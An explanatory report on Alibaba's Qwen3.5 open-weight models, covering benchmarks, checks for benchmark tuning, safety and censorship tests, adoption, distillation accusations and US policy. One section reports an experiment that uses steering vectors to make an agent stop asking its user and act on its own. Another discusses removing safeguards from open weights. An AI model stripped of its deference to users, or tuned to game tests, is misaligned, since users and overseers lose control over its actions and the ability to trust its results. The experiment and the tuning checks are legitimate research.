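Between the two later versions, the firm dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which Alibaba had reported 88.4% for Qwen3.5. It also dropped a test of banking tasks, added three other tests, and moved from version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench to version 4.0. Neither version includes IFBench, one of the tests on which Qwen3.5 did best. Replacing tests that models have nearly mastered helps the index tell new models apart but lowers the scores of older ones, so scores are comparable only within one version.

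On version 4.3.2, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B* gives 51 to Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, at its maximum reasoning effort. Even at low effort, Opus 5 scored 39, more than twice as much as Qwen3.5. (The same page lists 21 for Qwen3.5 with reasoning turned off, which is higher than its score with reasoning. That figure seems to be an estimate, since it has no supporting results.)

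### The smaller models

Most of the published scores for the smaller models come from Alibaba. The claim that attracted the most attention was that the 9B model beats gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model more than ten times its size. In Qwen's published results, the 9B model scored higher on 14 of the 22 language tests with scores for both models. It led by a lot on long documents, scoring 63.0 to 50.7 on one test. But it lost all four reasoning and coding tests, some by a wide margin, such as LiveCodeBench, where it scored 65.6 against 82.7. The 4B model had the same record against the smaller gpt-oss-20b, leading on 14 of 22 tests and trailing on all four reasoning and coding tests.

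The size comparison is also a little misleading. The OpenAI model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, so the 9B model does more computation per token. But the 9B model needs far less memory, so it runs on an ordinary laptop.

The 27B model generally beat the nominally larger 35B-A3B because it is dense and uses nine times as many parameters for each token. On SWE-bench Verified, Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-bench Verified (generic score)* lists 72.4 for the 27B model, and Codesota lists 69.2 for the 35B. Both sites collect results from elsewhere, and these scores probably come from Alibaba. The 35B model still beat GPT-5 mini, a smaller hosted OpenAI model, on 58 of the 74 tests Alibaba ran, according to the DeepLearning.AI article.

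Winkler tried the models on a short list of questions for *Qwen3.5 family*, a review for the German technology site heise online, and also found the 27B model very strong compared with the MoE models. With reasoning turned on, the small models tended to get stuck in endless loops, and the 0.8B model never reached an answer. Alibaba's scores do not show this problem.

The small models scored far below the latest US ones in a much newer test. *The Endless Exam* (2026) asks models to construct mathematical objects and scores each one relative to the best published result or a baseline. On 45 problems, the 27B and 9B models both scored 17 out of 100 after rounding, and the 4B model scored 8. Claude Opus 5 scored 52 and GPT-6 Astra 91. Only about half of the 27B model's constructions were valid. The US models are far larger and several months newer, so the scores reflect how far the field had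 moved by September 2026 and are weak evidence of how Qwen3.5 compared at launch.

### Did Alibaba tune the models to benchmarks?

A developer can raise a model's benchmark scores without making it much more useful. The model may have seen the test questions in training, or practised on tasks so similar to the tests that its skill does not transfer to other work. Alibaba Cloud denies training on such narrow tasks. It says it made its reinforcement learning tasks harder and more general "rather than optimizing for specific metrics or narrow categories of queries".

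If Qwen3.5 had memorized answers to SWE-bench Verified, its score should fall more than its rivals' on new problems of the same kind. SWE-rebench provides those problems:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, February | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 65.3 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 64.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76.4 | 59.9 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 62.3 | 18.3 |

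Qwen3.5's score fell by about as much as the other models' scores did. The comparison gives no sign that Qwen3.5 had an unusual advantage on the public test, though the two benchmarks use different software and settings, and 57 tasks is a small sample.

Practice on similar tasks is harder to rule out, because SWE-rebench has the same format as SWE-bench. Unfamiliar kinds of task are a better check, and another Chinese model did badly on them. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the tests its developer reported, but similar to the older GPT-5 on CAISI's own selection. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, while the gap on SWE-bench Verified was only five points. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

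Qwen3.5 may have the same weakness, but confirming that would require testing Qwen3.5 itself. Its falling index score is not enough to show it, because harder tests lower the scores of older US models too. Alibaba used five agent benchmarks to show the benefits of its reinforcement learning. These would be natural targets for tuning, yet Qwen3.5 did not beat all three US models on any of them, which is some evidence in Alibaba's favour. Alibaba may well have favoured tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, as other developers do, but the evidence does not show that it did so to an unusual degree.

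### Safety

None of the 84 tests in Alibaba Cloud's February post measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests or whether users can get around its refusals. The tests Qwen lists for the 9B and 4B models don't measure this either. The closest is SecCodeBench, which tests how secure a model's code is. The 397B model scored 68.3 on it, almost level with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5.

The security company F5 tested all eight models in May. *The Small Model Cliff* (2026) reports their scores on F5's CASI index, which is based on harmful requests and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Higher scores indicate safer models.

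| Model | CASI score |
|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1.44 |
| 2B | 1.28 |
| 4B | 80.00 |
| 9B | 81.83 |
| 27B | 88.06 |
| 35B-A3B | 86.68 |
| 122B-A10B | 91.03 |
| 397B-A17B | 92.37 |

F5 concluded that the two smallest models showed no measurable safety behaviour, since they refused almost nothing. It did not explain the sudden jump at 4B. Size may be the cause, or Alibaba may have trained the smallest models differently. The low scores matter less than they would for a stronger model, because the smallest models are less able to help with anything dangerous. But the scores are a problem for a company that puts one of these models in a public product and assumes it will refuse harmful requests.

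The three best Qwen3.5 models scored higher than most of the proprietary models F5 tests, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.15 that month. These scores apply to the models as Alibaba released them, but people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards, as CAISI pointed out in its GLM-5.2 report. Even a high-scoring model therefore offers little protection against a determined user.

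### Censorship

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or censor politically sensitive topics. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models, the previous generation, frequently made false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

Winkler asked the Qwen3.5 models about the status of Taiwan, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and whether the Chinese government suppresses reporting on them. Winkler found the new models significantly more restricted than earlier ones and concluded that they no longer comment on sensitive political issues at all. The models' written reasoning sometimes revealed the restrictions. Three questions are too few to measure how far the censorship extends, but they show that it is present in the downloadable models, since Winkler ran all but the largest on a local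 computer. If Qwen3.5 refuses to answer questions that Qwen3 answered falsely, users are less likely to be misled, because a refusal is easier to notice than a false answer.

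## Qwen3.5 in the US–China competition over open-weight models

By early 2026, Chinese companies made the most capable and the most downloaded open-weight models, while the leading US companies kept their best models closed. Qwen3.5 strengthened China's position, but two other Chinese models scored higher, and most of the evidence for Qwen's popularity predates the 3.5 release.

### A crowded February

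Qwen3.5 came out the day before Chinese New Year. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026) attributes the timing to rumours that DeepSeek would launch its V4 model before the holiday, which made rivals rush to release theirs first. V4 did not appear, but within a few weeks Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, Z.ai released GLM-5, MiniMax released M2.5 and Alibaba released Qwen3.5.

All four companies aimed their models at agent use. Kimi K2.5 was natively multimodal, like Qwen3.5, and could split a task among several agents working in parallel. Z.ai concentrated on long software projects, and MiniMax on office documents. Qwen3.5's main advantage over GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which both outscored it, was its smaller size. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters and activates 17 billion per token, compared with 744 billion and 40 billion for GLM-5, and about a trillion and 32 billion for Kimi K2.5.

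The US had fewer open-weight models. OpenAI had the two gpt-oss models, and Arcee, a much smaller company, had the Trinity family. *Latest open artifacts (#19)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) described gpt-oss as the most popular American open-weight release since Meta's Llama 3.1.

### Who uses Qwen

Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* compares Hugging Face downloads of 1,152 language models up to December 2025, two months before Qwen3.5's release. That December, people downloaded Qwen models more often than models from all the other organizations in the comparison combined, including DeepSeek and Meta. Small models accounted for much of Qwen's total. Five Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had more downloads than all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax together. Among large models, four of DeepSeek's had far more downloads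 than any of Qwen's. If this pattern continued, people probably downloaded Qwen3.5's small dense models much more often than the 397B model, which got most of the publicity.

Hugging Face counts a download whenever software requests a model's files, so download counts are noisy. A server that fetches the files again at every restart can add many downloads, while a company that copies them once and serves millions of customers may add only one. Another measure is the number of derivative models, which other developers make by training an existing model further. Hugging Face lists more than 200,000 variants of Qwen, but anyone can upload one, so Interconnects counts only those with more than five downloads. Qwen also had the largest share of these, and its share grew throughout 2025.

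Interconnects also has a Relative Adoption Metric, which compares a model's downloads with those of other models in its size class, so that small models don't score higher just because more people can run them. A score above 1 means that the model is on course to be among the ten most downloaded ever in its class. Brand and Lambert gave no score for Qwen3.5, because they published on 3 March, the day after the smallest models came out. They had tried the models and found them clearly better than Qwen3, but they wondered whether the hybrid attention design would slow adoption, since some open-source tools had trouble with it.

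Download counts do not show how companies use Qwen models. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customized Qwen models on servers in the US, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for the models, so this use would not appear in Alibaba's revenue. The article does not identify the version of Qwen, and Airbnb may not have been using Qwen3.5.

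### An experiment that needed the weights

Researchers can inspect and change the internal computations of a model they have downloaded, but not those of a hosted model. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, spending about $250 on rented computing. Yap aimed to adjust five traits that matter in an agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference to the user.

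Yap first trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that convert the model's internal vector into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each trait, Yap gave the model pairs of prompts, one written to bring the trait out and one to suppress it, and found the combination of features that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt. Yap then converted that combination back into a vector in the model's internal space, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal state as it runs should strengthen the trait without retraining.

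The test had 50 tasks in which the model could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Without the autonomy vector, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. At double strength, the vector cut that share to 5% and raised the share of calls that ran code from zero to 48%. At five times normal strength, the model stopped using tools.

Yap had expected the five vectors to control separate traits, but each mainly moved the model along the same scale, from asking to acting. The evidence for this is good for autonomy, tool use and deference, but weaker for persistence and risk. The vectors for those two traits mostly reduced the model's questions without replacing them with other actions. Yap counted a run as autonomous whenever the model asked the user nothing, so a model that had stopped doing anything would have scored as highly autonomous.

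Adding the risk vector did not make the model act more, even though the vector's features predicted whether a prompt called for boldness or caution about as well as the tool-use features predicted tool use. This failure is useful because it shows that a pattern inside a model can predict its behavior without causing it. Yap also found that steering had no detectable effect if it began only once the model was writing its answer, and concluded that the choice to ask or act is set while the model processes the prompt. These results come from one model and 50 tasks per setting.

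Yap acknowledges that someone who runs the model can misuse the published vectors to make an agent stop checking with its user.

### Do open models ever catch up?

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the US research institute Ai2, thinks each release like Qwen3.5 sets off the same overexcited discussion. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, written the day after Qwen3.5 came out, Lambert (2026) estimated that the best open models were about six months behind the best closed ones, and saw no sign of the gap closing. In his view, by the time an open model can do a task, the best closed models can do more valuable ones. He also suspected that public benchmarks understate the gap because developers can tune their models to the tests, and mentioned "numerous complaints" that Alibaba had done so with Qwen3.5. Faults in Alibaba's own hosted service may have caused some of the odd behaviour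 behind those complaints. The independent coding results in the previous section gave no sign that Qwen3.5 was tuned to benchmarks more than its rivals were.

Recode China AI put the gap at only three months, but later evidence fits Lambert's estimate better. The US government's testers judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. Its example was a Chinese open-weight model that could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release "just five months earlier". This is alarming if safety depended on a six-month lead, but it still implies a lag of about five months.

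The case against Lambert's emphasis is that most users do not need the best model. Recode China AI argues that price matters more as companies move from chatbots to agents, which can use 10 to 100 times as many tokens. A company can also adapt an open model to its own work and keep its data on its own machines. Airbnb chose Qwen over American alternatives because it was "fast and cheap", according to a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*.

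Lambert accepts much of this, describing "incredible cost-reductions" once a permissively licensed model can do a given task and noting that companies often set up an open model that is good enough and never replace it. Lambert also predicts that open models will have their greatest influence on research and on the spread of AI outside the richest countries, with Qwen as the default model for researchers.

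So the disagreement is about how much of AI's value lies in the hardest tasks. Qwen3.5 can easily summarize support calls, and a six-month lag matters little to Airbnb for that work. A company that wants an agent to do a day of skilled programming has more reason to pay for the best model. On hard tasks, a cheaper model can also lose its price advantage if it needs more tokens or attempts, as Qwen3.5 did against GPT-5.2 on SWE-rebench.

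### What Alibaba did next

Junyang Lin, the technical lead of the Qwen team, resigned in early March, days after Alibaba released the last of the eight open-weight Qwen3.5 models. Lin was the team's best-known figure, and the departure raised concern that Alibaba would turn away from research and open releases. Alibaba said it would continue with open source. Later that month it put its AI work into a new unit, Alibaba Token Hub, under its chief executive, Eddie Wu. The unit combines the teams that develop the models with the business that sells access to them. Lin later founded a start-up whose investors include Tencent, one of Alibaba's main rivals.

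The releases since then allow a rough check on Alibaba's assurance:

| Generation (2026) | Hosted only | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, April | Plus | some models, under Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7, May–June | Max and Plus | none |
| Qwen3.8, August | Flash, and the full version of Max | 2.4-trillion-parameter model and Flash-Next, under Alibaba's own licences; 27B, under Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen4, November–December | Max | 35B-A3B, under Apache 2.0 |

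Alibaba kept publishing weights, and the largest Qwen3.8 model is about six times the size of the largest Qwen3.5 model. But the Qwen3.8 model's licence requires model providers with more than $50 million in revenue over 12 months to get a commercial licence from Alibaba. In July, Alibaba previewed the model as its first multimodal model with more than a trillion parameters and called it "second only to Fable 5", Anthropic's model (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*). The downloadable version, however, does not accept images.

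The newest release, Qwen4-35B-A3B, is closer to Qwen3.5 and has the same licence. Alibaba released it on 4 December. It accepts text, images and video and has a native context window of more than a million tokens, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). It also has the sparse attention that Alibaba introduced with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

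In the two most recent generations, Alibaba has given its smaller models the permissive licence and kept commercial control of the largest. It placed no such restriction on Qwen3.5, even on the 397B model. Alibaba has an ordinary commercial motive for the change, since other companies can sell access to an Apache-licensed model without paying it anything. It had also kept Qwen3-Max closed while Lin was technical lead, so the change should not be attributed to Lin's departure.

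### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer might have the teacher solve thousands of programming problems, keep the good solutions and train the student to produce similar ones. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, a former Alibaba engineer says distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they pay for one expensive answer and can use it repeatedly. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers openly described a form of distillation in which they used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce multilingual training material for small Qwen models.

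In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale and by illicit means. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from US models, partly through reseller networks that hid where the requests came from, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

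The agencies say that in late 2025 Alibaba distilled several Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its own models' software engineering and customer-service dialogue, among other skills. They refer to the "Qwen family" but don't mention Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, so some of the distilled material could have gone into it, but this is a guess based on the timing. The advisory's dates are also not always reliable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by the middle of that year.

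People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with US models. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting on actual theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. Lambert thought distillation probably explained a large part of the catching up, but was becoming less important as developers relied more on reinforcement learning. Alibaba's account of Qwen3.5's post-training fits that shift, but does not rule out distillation, because developers can combine the two methods.

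### Congress and the risk of dependence

The investigation that produced the details about Airbnb began in April 2026, and the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published their findings on 20 November. They looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading US models. DoorDash alone had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, IANS reported.

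In their foreword, the chairmen discuss Chinese open-weight models in general and do not mention Qwen3.5. They compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because people can copy, modify and rename them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

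The comparison with Huawei is weaker in other ways. Airbnb's models run on American servers, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Alibaba also can't raise the price of Qwen3.5 or withdraw it, because the Apache licence is irrevocable. A company that builds on it could still come to depend on Alibaba for improved versions, and the stricter Qwen3.8 licence is the kind of change in terms that the chairmen warn about. They add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Other risks don't depend on where a model runs or what it costs, such as Alibaba's censorship, which comes with the downloaded weights.

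*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Members of Congress had already taken up a bill in September that would promote US open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

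Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that China was using state policy and capital to kill off competition, and that companies would always put lower upfront costs ahead of security. The Chinese response came earlier, in the summer, when the committees asked DoorDash for information. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Their warning about costs is reasonable for now, because the committees themselves found that no US open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. A company that had to give up Qwen would probably pay more or settle for a weaker model.
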